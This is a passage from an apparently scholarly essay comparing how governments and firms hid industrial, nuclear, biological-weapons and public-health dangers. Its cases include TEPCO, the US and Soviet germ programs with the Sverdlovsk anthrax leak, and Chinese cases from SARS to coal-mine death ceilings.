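The most effective punishment for a private owner, then, came from a regulator that could stop it earning money. But the threat of losing income also gives a company a motive to cheat. False leak tests kept Unit 2 running when honest ones could have shut it down. In terms of the earlier decision model, the cost of admitting the leak was high, and the chance of exposure was low as long as the reactor ran normally and the staff kept quiet. Without the accident, Hartman's account might never have come out.

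### The Tokyo Electric Power Company

Japan has a free press and competitive elections, and its largest nuclear operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was also private. In August 2002 the government announced 29 cases in which TEPCO appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records since the 1980s. Some of these records concealed cracks in the steel structures around reactor cores. Investigators soon found that workers at Fukushima Daiichi had also pumped air into a containment vessel during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 so that it would pass.

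This disclosure also came from a whistleblower, Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric and wrote to the Japanese ministry in 2000. The ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, took two years to make the case public, and meanwhile gave his name to TEPCO. The disclosure led TEPCO's president and chairman to resign, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for inspection.

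None of this made TEPCO frank about the risk of a tsunami. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the company repeatedly ignored estimates, some from its own experts, that the seawall at Fukushima Daiichi was too low. In March 2011 a 15-meter tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

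For two months TEPCO described the reactors as having "core damage" and avoided the word "meltdown". Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent of the core, and by 14 March it estimated that the damage had passed that level. In 2016 outside lawyers found that the company's president had told staff not to use the word. The lawyers suspected pressure from the prime minister's office but had no proof, and the politicians denied applying any.

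Avoiding the word did less harm than the Soviet silence, because by the evening of 12 March the government had ordered people within 20 km of the plant to leave. It probably did make people trust later statements less. TEPCO was effectively nationalized when it admitted the concealment, since the Japanese state had taken majority control in 2012. State ownership therefore didn't prevent the admission, though it wasn't what prompted it. The pressure came from Niigata prefecture, which was investigating the accident and whose elected governor could hold up the restart of another TEPCO plant.

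### An easy case for openness

Comparing Three Mile Island with Hanford makes private ownership look better for disclosure, but the two plants differed in much more than their owners. No classification law covered the accident at Three Mile Island, and the station was ten miles from a state capital full of reporters. The release was also small, so people's radiation doses were fairly reassuring once officials knew them. A company that had contaminated a whole region's milk would have had far more to lose by admitting it.

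American law had also changed. Neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the Sunshine Act of 1976 existed when Hanford's managers were making their decisions in 1949. The Sunshine Act requires agencies such as the NRC to open most meetings and keep records of closed ones, so the public could read within weeks what the commissioners had said to each other in private on 30 March. Hendrie had compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions", a remark that a British minister in 1957 could have kept secret for thirty years.

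A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama is a better guide to the effect of ownership. The plant was civilian and regulated by the NRC, but the federal government owned it through the Tennessee Valley Authority. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment. The NRC investigated, Congress held public hearings that September, and the NRC published a critical review the next February. No radiation escaped, which made openness easier. But this state-owned plant, which had an outside regulator and no military secrets, got much the same public scrutiny as the privately owned plant at Three Mile Island.

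## The Soviet and American biological weapons programs compared

Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry had different kinds of owner under the same political system. The biological weapons programs allow the opposite comparison, because both were state-owned and secret, but only the American government faced elections and a free press. The United States gave up its weapons, while the Soviet Union expanded its program. Before that, the American program had sprayed bacteria over San Francisco without telling residents.

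### The American program, 1943 to 1969

The Army opened its main laboratory in 1943 at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland. About 4,000 people worked on the program at its wartime peak. The Army tested weapons at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, and in the 1950s it began producing germs in bulk at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. It developed anthrax to kill people, Q fever and brucellosis to make them too ill to fight, and fungi to destroy crops.

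A small weight of germs can infect a large area, so the American stocks were fairly small. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) puts the anthrax at 220 pounds. Germs also die in storage, so the Army had to keep replacing them. Replacing the wheat rust, a crop fungus, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000, according to a 1969 summary by the National Security Council staff. The same staff found no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons.

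The War Department publicly disclosed the existence of the American program in January 1946, and soon afterwards Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist who had worked at Camp Detrick, published an article and a book on germ warfare. Zilinskas reports that some Soviet weapons scientists considered Rosebury's writings the main reason the Soviet Union strengthened its own program in the 1950s. Congress funded the American program every year, but few members knew what the Army was testing or where.

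### Bacteria over San Francisco

In September 1950 a Navy ship off San Francisco released clouds of bacteria towards the city six times in about a week. The Army was testing whether an enemy ship could infect a coastal city, and it used bacteria it thought harmless as a stand-in for anthrax. One was *Serratia marcescens*, whose red colonies are easy to recognize. The Army calculated from air samples taken around the bay that nearly all of the city's 800,000 people had inhaled at least 5,000 particles.

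Within weeks, eleven patients at a Stanford University hospital in the city had *Serratia* infections, which were unfamiliar to its doctors, and one of the patients, Edward Nevin, died. The doctors, who didn't know about the test, published an account of the outbreak the next year. The bacteria may not have come from the ship. The patients had all recently had medical procedures, other hospitals reported no similar outbreak, and nobody has matched the patients' strain to the Army's.

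Nevin's family learned about the test from newspapers in 1976 and sued the government. They lost, partly because of the same legal immunity that protected the government from lawsuits by Hanford's downwinders. The downwinders could sue the contractors instead, but Nevin's family had no contractor to sue because the military had carried out the test itself.

The Army later counted 239 open-air tests that it had run between 1949 and 1969. Wampler quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin on some of them. Men dropped light bulbs full of bacteria, standing in for weapons agents, in the New York subway, and others sprayed bacteria from briefcases at Washington's National Airport. In Utah, the Army blew real Q fever germs over vaccinated Seventh-day Adventist soldiers. The soldiers had volunteered, but the commuters and the people of San Francisco had no chance to refuse.

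### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep near Dugway sickened or died after an aircraft sprayed a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon rather than a biological one, in a test there. The Army first denied involvement, then paid the ranchers without fully accepting blame. A nerve gas leak on Okinawa in 1969, plans to dump old chemical weapons at sea, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam kept chemical weapons in the news.

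On 30 April 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons. According to Wampler, Laird said he wanted it because he expected criticism. Kissinger agreed and ordered the studies in May. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and Kissinger's former colleague, sent him papers arguing that germ weapons were dangerous and of little use. The president's science advisers also recommended giving them up.

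In a summary of October 1969, the National Security Council staff argued that germs are slow, hard to control and unpredictable in their effects. If an enemy attacked with germs, the United States would need time to discover the attack and strike back with its own, and the enemy's population would fall ill only later. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would add little to the destruction. The staff concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political consequences of keeping them would be "unacceptable". Germs that only disabled people might help against a poor and unprepared enemy, but only if the United States used them first. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed keeping the full range of weapons.

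The American program had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the program. The weapons could probably have killed large numbers of people, but the government already had nuclear weapons that could do this.

The council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons and tear gas, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The question of biological weapons seems to have been nearly settled by then. A law restricting open-air tests took effect the next day. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, both lethal and disabling, and limit its research to defense. For chemical weapons, he ruled out only first use, and the United States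 kept its nerve gas for retaliation. Wampler is mistaken in writing that Nixon also ended the offensive chemical program.

Public pressure best explains why the government reviewed its weapons in 1969, but military judgment better explains which ones it gave up. The sheep deaths and most of the angry headlines concerned chemical weapons, yet Nixon kept those and gave up biological weapons. If the armed services had valued biological weapons as much as nerve gas, he would probably have kept them too.

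Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. According to his chief of staff's diary, he had Kissinger tell White House staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved this. A Soviet leader couldn't have won public approval this way without admitting that the country had a biological weapons program.

### What the CIA kept

The National Security Council sent the order ending the American program, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), to the director of Central Intelligence as well as to the military. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. But a CIA chemist, Nathan Gordon, kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in an agency building in Washington.

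The CIA found the toxin in 1975 and told Frank Church's Senate committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies. The committee questioned Gordon and two CIA directors, one of them retired, in public hearings that September. Wampler cites an inventory among the committee's exhibits as evidence that the agency had also kept 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus, though the hearings dealt mostly with toxins. Even if the agency kept only the toxin, part of the government had disobeyed the president for five years without his knowledge.

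The tests over cities became public separately. After the press reported the San Francisco test in 1976, the Army wrote a two-volume history of its germ program, which a Senate health subcommittee published with its hearings of March and May 1977. The history covered the open-air tests, the experiments on volunteers, and research contracts with universities and companies. Many of the people who had breathed the bacteria in San Francisco in 1950 were dead by then. But the Army had to explain itself in public, which the Soviet Ministry of Defense never did.

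### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty to ban germ weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States, according to Leitenberg. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans only types and quantities of germs and toxins that a country can't justify by a peaceful or protective purpose. A country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, so an inspector who finds anthrax has to judge what it is for.

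The convention provides for no inspectors, however. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington had some reason to accept these weak terms, because Nixon had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation without keeping any. Nixon (1969) assured the public that American intelligence would go on watching other countries' programs.

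The US government wasn't watching the Soviet program very effectively. In October 1969, the National Security Council staff wrote that no nation was known to consider germ warfare important to its security. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) was the government's first yearly check on the new policy. According to Wampler's summary, it said that intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs was inadequate. By the time the president received the review in February 1971, Moscow was planning to expand its program.

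### Why Moscow went the other way

The Soviet program began with a secret decree in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Zilinskas attributes this to Soviet generals' belief that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and to the long suppression of genetics, which had left the country short of biologists who understood the subject. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat, claimed that the military command had considered ending the program. He may have been wrong, since a secret decree of August 1967 called for preparations to match the Americans. Still, some Soviet generals seem to have had much the same doubts as their American counterparts.

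In Washington, scientists used those doubts to argue against the program, while in Moscow the scientists who had the leaders' attention argued for a better one. Yuri Ovchinnikov, Biopreparat's chief scientific promoter, presented genetic engineering as a way to create germs that were more useful as weapons, and General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed germ warfare work for decades, supported him. American biologists, unlike Ovchinnikov, could get money for modern laboratories without offering the government a weapon.

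The United States may also have encouraged the Soviet program by accident. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the American government spread false information in the late 1960s to make Moscow think that the United States had a secret germ program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose book the organization is summarizing, call this "a horrendous mistake". The deception may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped their program. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) says they also argue that this belief led the Soviets to produce more anthrax weapons. The two programs therefore weren't independent. American deception may partly explain why the Soviet one grew, though it can't explain why it lasted until 1992.

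### Biopreparat and its masters

The new program had a civilian part and a military part. The Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the main decisions. Smirnov's directorate in the Ministry of Defense specified the weapons it wanted. Biopreparat, which nominally belonged to the civilian microbiological industry, did much of the research and built factories that could switch to making weapons in a war. Its scientists worked on human diseases under the code name Ferment, while a program called Ekology, which involved the agriculture ministry, covered diseases of animals and crops.

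Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how their superiors made these decisions. A scientist who disapproved of one project might not have known what the others were for, and would have had nobody outside the system to tell.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five Soviet military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, slightly more than Leitenberg's estimate of 40 to 50 in all. Estimates of the staff depend heavily on Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says that Biopreparat alone employed about 30,000 people and the whole program about 60,000. Alibek was senior enough to know the first figure, but the second includes military institutes that he didn't run. He also became a well-known consultant on germ weapons, which gave him some reason to emphasize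 the threat. Even if he doubled the true number, the Soviet program was several times larger than the American one had been in 1945.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, a plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air. The plant belonged to the Ministry of Defense, not to Biopreparat. According to Zilinskas, the ministry had built it in a former infantry school, supposedly for research on military hygiene, and used it to mass-produce germs for weapons.

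Nobody outside the ministry knows exactly what went wrong. Alibek says that workers removed a clogged air filter from a drying machine and the next shift started the machine without a new one. This is plausible, but he wasn't there and heard the story later.

Within days, people began arriving at hospitals with what looked like pneumonia. On 10 April a pathologist, Faina Abramova, found signs of anthrax in an autopsy. Health officials handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but said the disease came from the meat of infected animals. The KGB took the hospital records, but Abramova and a colleague, Lev Grinberg, kept their notes and tissue samples.

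The meat story had some basis, since livestock in the region did get anthrax and people can catch it by eating infected meat. Its main defender, General Piotr Burgasov, was a senior health official, but he had also been a deputy head of the Soviet program for defense against germ weapons. In 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility of an accident at a weapons plant, and the Soviet Union denied it. Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, found the Soviet explanation plausible for most of the 1980s.

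Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The researchers had no hospital records, so they used gravestones, a list of the dead that officials had compiled for compensation, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and asked where each had been during the day in early April.

Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 km south-east from the military plant. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this strip on Monday 2 April. Several were reservists who normally lived elsewhere and had come for a course that started that day. Farther out along the same line, sheep and cows had died in six villages. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, regardless of the wind. Abramova and Grinberg's samples also showed that the victims had breathed in the spores,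 because the worst damage was in the chest.

The team estimated in *Science* in 1994 that the plant might have released less than a gram of spores. The 66 deaths are a minimum, since the researchers could count only victims they could identify. Alibek estimates about 105, but on weaker evidence.

More people probably died because of the secrecy. Antibiotics work much better against anthrax if doctors give them early, and for the first eight days the doctors didn't know what they were treating. We can't say how many people a prompt warning would have saved, because we don't know when the plant's managers realized that spores had escaped.

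Boris Yeltsin ran the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak.

### Defectors, visits and an admission

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they had little idea of the scale. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. The American and British governments protested privately. In January 1991 Soviet officials let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites, where the experts saw equipment that the officials couldn't convincingly explain as being for vaccine research.

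Gorbachev's part in this is unclear. Alibek says that he helped draft an order in May 1990 to end the offensive work, and that a superior slipped in a paragraph telling Biopreparat to keep its factories ready for production. If this is true, even the head of a one-party state couldn't easily stop the program, or didn't try very hard. But Alibek had reasons to present himself as a reformer, and the story depends largely on his word.

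In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet team that visited the old American sites. He writes that he could see the production plant at Pine Bluff was no longer in use, but that his superiors still wanted a report saying the Americans had a program. The Americans had ended their program in public and let outsiders inspect the remains, so his superiors had less excuse for believing it still existed than they would have had in 1970.

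Yeltsin ordered the program closed in 1992, and that September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its sites to visits. Foreign experts visited several civilian sites but never entered the military institutes. According to Zilinskas, senior officials have again claimed since Vladimir Putin became president that the program was purely defensive.

### What the regimes changed

The Soviet and American programs began in similar ways, and regime type doesn't predict which countries started a biological weapons program. By the Second World War, Britain and Canada had programs, as did the Soviet Union and Japan, and France had run a small one in the 1930s. Zilinskas finds that Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy had no offensive programs.

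Democracy did not stop the secret American program from exposing people without their consent. In the San Francisco test, the Americans deliberately exposed a city to bacteria they believed to be safe. The Soviet smallpox accident at the Aral Sea was similar in some ways. During an open-air test at an island site, the wind carried smallpox virus to a research ship, and a scientist on board took the infection home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates the accident to 1972 and counts five deaths, while a Soviet medical report that emerged in 2002 gives 1971 and three deaths. The Soviet test was far more dangerous because it used smallpox, although it took place on a remote island.

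| Event | First official story | How the truth came out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco test, 1950 | None | Newspapers, 1976 | 26 years |
| Dugway sheep, 1968 | Denial | A senator released an Army document | About a week |
| Aralsk smallpox, 1971 or 1972 | None | A retired general's interview and a Soviet medical report, 2001–02 | 30 years |
| CIA toxins, from 1970 | None | The CIA told a Senate committee, 1975 | 5 years |
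| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Tainted meat | Yeltsin's admission in 1992, then Meselson's study | 13 years |

The delays were not consistently shorter in the democracy. People in Sverdlovsk waited half as long for an admission as people in San Francisco, although that was partly because the Soviet government collapsed. The sheep deaths came to light quickly because thousands of animals had died on private ranches, where the deaths were hard to hide.

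The programs differed most clearly in whether anyone could stop them and make the decision last. Scientists outside the American program could argue against it because they knew it existed. Nixon ended it while it was working well, and he had something to gain from announcing the decision publicly. The Defense Department then destroyed the stocks and gave up its laboratories at Fort Detrick and its plant at Pine Bluff. Restarting the program in secret would have been difficult. Soviet leaders could expand their program while signing the treaty banning biological weapons, because no legislator or newspaper at home could ask about it.

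The American system also made it easier to admit harm, though slowly. The Army didn't disclose its city tests until reporters found them, but it then published a history of its own program. In Russia, the main admission came from a new president speaking about a fallen government, and his successors retracted part of it. The end of one-party rule was enough to get the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak acknowledged. But even with competitive elections and private newspapers for much of the 1990s, Russia kept its military institutes closed to foreign inspectors, who therefore couldn't check whether the program had ended.

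## Concealment in reform-era China under mixed ownership

From 1978 the Chinese Communist Party let private firms, foreign investors and local governments run much of the economy, but kept its monopoly on power and its control over the press and the courts. China therefore has many kinds of owner under one regime. If state ownership were the main reason for hiding danger, private and part-private firms should have been more open than state bodies. But in four well-known cases between 2002 and 2015, each with a different kind of owner, somebody hid something important.

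### SARS in public hospitals

SARS is a severe pneumonia that infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349. Public hospitals and health offices responded to the outbreak. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) dates the earliest known case to mid-November 2002, in the southern province of Guangdong. On 27 January 2003, a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret", but nobody authorized to open it was available for three days.

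Under Chinese secrecy rules, an infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorized, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke earlier risked prosecution. This was regime censorship, since the disease had nothing to do with weapons. But the army, which ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, made the concealment worse by keeping their SARS figures from the health ministry until mid-April.

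The secrecy also stopped officials from warning each other. Guangdong's health authorities couldn't discuss the report with other provinces, so the Beijing doctors who admitted northern China's first patient on 2 March knew little about the disease. The operators at Chernobyl also didn't know about the Leningrad accident. But the secret report didn't mention that the disease was contagious, so some of the harm came from ignorance rather than secrecy. By the end of February, nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were health workers.

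Guangdong officials held press conferences on 11 February, three days after text messages about a "deadly flu" began to spread. They stopped press coverage again on 23 February, shortly before the annual session of the national legislature. Beijing's city government hid its own outbreak from the party leadership as well as the public. On 2 April a meeting chaired by the premier, Wen Jiabao, declared the disease under effective control, based on what the health ministry had told it.

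Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, knew this was false and wrote to two television stations. Neither used his message, but *Time* magazine published the story on 9 April. Later that month the government raised its count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339. It also dismissed the city's mayor and the health minister, as the China Media Project recounts. The government then brought the disease under control in about two months, which supports the view that an authoritarian government can act quickly once it wants to.

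### Melamine in baby milk

Sanlu, a dairy company in the northern city of Shijiazhuang, was one of China's largest makers of infant formula. The New Zealand dairy cooperative Fonterra owned 43 percent of it and had seats on its board. Some of Sanlu's suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. Laboratories estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed their tests. The melamine caused kidney stones in babies. By the official count, about 300,000 children became ill and six died.

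Parents had been complaining about Sanlu's formula since December 2007. By 2 August 2008, Sanlu had test results showing melamine. It told its directors and the city government, and asked the city for help in managing the press. The Beijing Olympics were about to open. The company quietly withdrew some of its formula from shops, but parents heard nothing and the city didn't tell the province for more than a month. Parents could have protected their children by changing what the children drank, as with iodine-131 after Chernobyl.

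Fonterra said it had pressed for a public recall and local officials had refused. Although Fonterra was based in a democracy and held a large stake in Sanlu, it kept the secret from the public for nearly six weeks. But it told the New Zealand government, which informed Beijing directly in early September. On 11 September the journalist Jian Guangzhou named Sanlu in a Shanghai newspaper, after other papers had written about sick babies without naming the brand. Sanlu announced a recall that evening.

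Foreign ownership made little difference to what parents were told in August, but it helped the news get past the city officials. Inspectors found melamine in the products of 22 companies. Sanlu went bankrupt, its chairwoman was sentenced to life in prison, and two other people were executed. The authorities also punished some of the people who wanted answers. Zhao Lianhai, whose son had been ill, organized other parents and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison in 2010. People who lived downwind of Hanford waited much longer for the facts, but they were not jailed for demanding more information.

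### A railway ministry and a private warehouse

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, in eastern China, and 40 people died. The Ministry of Railways owned the line, ran the trains and judged their safety, so it regulated itself almost entirely. It couldn't hide the crash, because passengers posted about it online within minutes. But workers broke up and buried part of the wreckage within a day. The ministry's spokesman said they had needed firm ground for the rescue, but much of the public suspected they were destroying evidence.

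Newspapers attacked the ministry for almost a week, until censors ordered them to stop. The ministry had at first blamed lightning. In December a government investigation blamed both lightning and badly designed signals, which the ministry had carelessly approved, and named 54 officials for punishment. In 2013 the government broke up the ministry, giving the trains to a state company and safety regulation to a separate agency. This reform ended the ministry's regulation of itself without changing state ownership.

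The warehouse that exploded in the port of Tianjin on 12 August 2015 was privately owned. Its operator, Ruihai, stored dangerous chemicals in far larger quantities than its permits allowed and closer to homes than the rules permitted. The explosions killed 173 people, more than 100 of them firefighters. The two main owners, a former executive of a state chemical company and the son of a former police chief at the port, had put their shares in other people's names. They later told the state news agency that they had used their connections to get approvals.

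Local officials said little in the first days, and censors closed websites and social media accounts for spreading rumors. Chinese reporters still investigated who owned Ruihai and what it had stored. In 2016 courts convicted 49 people. About half were officials, and most of the rest were employees of Ruihai or the private firm that had certified its safety.

| Case | Owner | Who hid what | For how long | Who exposed it | What changed |
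|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | Public health bodies | Guangdong and Beijing officials hid the outbreak and then its size | About two weeks in Guangdong, about seven in Beijing | Text messages, then a military surgeon and a foreign magazine | Two senior dismissals, daily reporting of cases |
| Sanlu, 2008 | Company 43 percent owned by Fonterra | The company and city officials hid the melamine | Nearly six weeks after the tests | New Zealand's government and a Shanghai newspaper | Bankruptcy, prosecutions, a food safety law |
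| Wenzhou, 2011 | State ministry | The ministry played down its own part in the cause | Five months | Passengers and newspapers, then state investigators | Ministry broken up |
| Tianjin, 2015 | Private firm | The owners hid their shareholdings and the scale of the danger | Up to nearly three years | The explosion, then reporters and state investigators | 49 convictions |

Dangerous secrets lasted under every kind of owner, and Ruihai, the private firm, did no better than the ministry. In three of the cases, the concealment began below the national government. Private firms in democracies hide things too, as the falsified leak tests at Three Mile Island showed, so Ruihai's behavior alone is weak evidence about the regime. The Sanlu case is stronger evidence, because a city government knew that babies were drinking contaminated milk and helped keep it quiet. Four famous cases can't show whether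 state or private firms in China hide more on average.

### Deaths in state and private coal mines

Coal mining offers a much larger comparison, and it appears to favor state ownership. Around 2005, official figures showed roughly one death per million tonnes of coal in large state mines, two or three in smaller mines owned by local governments, and five or six in township and private mines.

Part of the gap comes from counting deaths per tonne instead of per miner. Suppose every miner runs the same risk, one death a year for every 1,000 workers. A mechanized mine that produces 1,000 tonnes per worker will have one death per million tonnes, while a mine where men use picks and produce 200 tonnes each will have five. The large state mines had most of the machinery, so deaths per tonne make them look safer than deaths per miner would.

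The small mines were probably also more dangerous per miner, but often for reasons other than private ownership. Many worked thin or leftover seams with poor ventilation and untrained migrant workers, and many had no licence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* argues that a lack of legal protection for private investment was a major cause of accidents. Township and village mines grew from 17 percent of output in 1979 to 46 percent in 1997, but the government never gave investors a clear legal right to keep what they had built. An owner who may lose a mine next year has little reason to buy ventilation equipment that takes ten years to pay for itself. If this is right, the problem was insecure private ownership, and the regime was partly responsible for the insecurity.

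State mines also had some of the worst single accidents. An explosion at the state-owned Sunjiawan mine in the north-east killed 214 people in February 2005. In 2009 the coal province of Shanxi forced many small mines to close or merge into larger, mostly state-owned companies. China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group based in Hong Kong, accepted that this might reduce corruption but called it "untenable" to rely on nationalization alone. It argued that miners had no right to stand up for their own safety under either kind of owner. It later acknowledged that the restructuring had led to fewer deaths in Shanxi. Because the mergers changed both the size of the mines and their ownership, we can't tell which change saved lives.

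It also mattered which level of government controlled the state mines. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, studied what happened when Beijing handed power over coal mining to lower levels of government and then took it back. They argue that local officials let mines use dangerous but profitable methods, and that such deals are easier to make when the officials who regulate a mine are local. An earlier version, Jia and Nie (2011), *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used provincial figures from 1995 to 2005 and found higher death rates in the decentralized years, 1998 to 2000, than in the years on either side. Their model also predicts fewer deaths where the media can expose the deals. The mines they were mainly concerned with belonged to the state throughout, so ownership can't explain the change, although three years is a short period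 and other things were happening in the industry.

### Former mayors in the boardroom

If collusion with officials is the real danger, its effects should also appear outside coal mining and in firms with private shareholders. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, tested this using data from 2008 to 2013 on publicly listed companies in mining, oil refining, chemicals, metals and construction. The data covered 1,332 workers' deaths over 1,475 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

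Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and unconnected firms had 0.024. Connected firms were also bigger and the state owned a larger share of them, which could make the raw gap misleading. Fisman and Wang therefore controlled for sales, profits, investment, the state's share of ownership, industry, province and year. Connected firms still had about 0.05 more deaths a year per 1,000 employees, or about three times the death rate of unconnected firms.

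Fisman and Wang also looked at just the companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, where the difference was a little more than double. This doesn't rule out that companies hire a former mayor just when they are about to expand into riskier work, and they call for some caution in interpreting their results.

Controlling for state ownership made no difference to the result, and the state's share didn't consistently predict the number of deaths at each company. A firm's links to officials mattered more than whether the government held its shares. This is the most direct evidence we have on ownership in China, but it comes from large listed companies, which are safer than average and nearly all answer to some part of the state.

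Former officials seem to have kept inspectors away before fatal accidents, but they couldn't protect the company once workers had died. Among companies whose connections changed, the press reported a major safety violation in 4.6 percent of the unconnected firm-years without a death and in none of the connected ones, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.11). In years with a death, the rate was 16 percent for both groups. Over the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected firms' share prices fell about 8 percent more than other firms'. Connected executives often left, but most found senior jobs elsewhere.

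China had tried to give inspectors more independence. Until 2001 the coal ministry was responsible for both coal output and mine safety. The government then created a separate national safety agency. But the local safety boards that did most of the enforcement still depended on local officials, whose careers depended on investment and growth. This gave mayors a reason to protect any large employer, whether it belonged to the state, a foreign cooperative or the son of a police chief.

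### Death ceilings

From 2004 the central government also judged officials on safety. It gave each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths, called a "death ceiling", which the province divided among its cities. Provinces then began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who exceeded their ceilings. By mid-2014, 20 of 31 provincial governments had adopted them.

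After a province adopted the rules, death rates fell, mainly at connected firms. But these firms were also fined less often for pollution afterwards, and Fisman and Wang suspect the firms had begun using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. The provinces didn't adopt the rules at random, so both results are only suggestive.

In their second study, Fisman and Wang asked whether the reported death counts were accurate, a question Fisman discusses in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). They compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling, separately for each type of accident. In every category, many provinces reported totals just below the ceiling and very few reported totals just above it.

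Better safety alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. A province with a ceiling of 100 deaths might improve its safety enough to expect 95. If each death were independent, the total would still typically vary by about ten from year to year, and the province would exceed its ceiling in nearly three years out of ten. Accidents that kill several people at once make the total even less predictable. An official could stop dangerous work in December when the total reached 98, which would save lives and also produce some clustering just below the ceiling. But Fisman and Wang think manipulation is a more likely explanation for such a sharp break.

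In the earlier decision model, a ceiling makes the penalty for admitting a death depend on how many there have already been. If the ceiling is 100, admitting the sixtieth death does an official little harm, but admitting the hundred-and-first may prevent a promotion, so the official has the most reason to hide that one. Provinces with these incentives had larger falls in reported deaths, and the incentives probably both saved lives and encouraged false reports.

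Disclosure law also affected how many deaths firms reported. In 2008 China introduced stricter disclosure rules and heavier penalties for hiding workplace deaths, and the share of listed firms reporting at least one death rose eightfold in a single year. Most of those firms can't have suddenly become dangerous. The regime and the owners had not changed, so a one-party state can get companies to report deaths much more honestly when its leaders want them to.

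### When Beijing wants the truth

China's leaders often want local failures exposed, as the theory of partial press freedom predicts. After the Sunjiawan explosion, the CECC, a US congressional commission that monitors China, published *High Officials Frustrated with China's Coal Mine Disasters* (2005). It cited a labor researcher who thought that press coverage had been excellent and that most of the trouble lay with lower levels of government and mine owners. He said national safety officials would do more if they had more authority.

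In January 2013 the owners of a mine in the western province of Gansu tried to hide a flood that had killed four workers. A whistleblower told the safety authorities, and 33 mining and government officials were punished, according to a state news agency report cited by Radio Free Asia. The whistleblower could expose the cover-up without an election or a free press, but needed a higher official who was willing to listen. When a national ministry was responsible for the failure, as at Wenzhou, censors ended the coverage within a week.

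The fall in mining deaths is the strongest evidence that one-party rule is not a sufficient explanation for dangerous industry. By the official count, nearly 7,000 people died in Chinese coal mines in 2002 and 931 in 2014. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, is almost certain that the improvement is real. He gives some of the credit to economic development and changes in the labor market, but he thinks government policy was central to how fast and how far deaths fell. He doesn't accept Chinese statistics uncritically, and in 2013 he told Radio Free Asia that a claimed improvement of 30 percent in one year was hard to believe.

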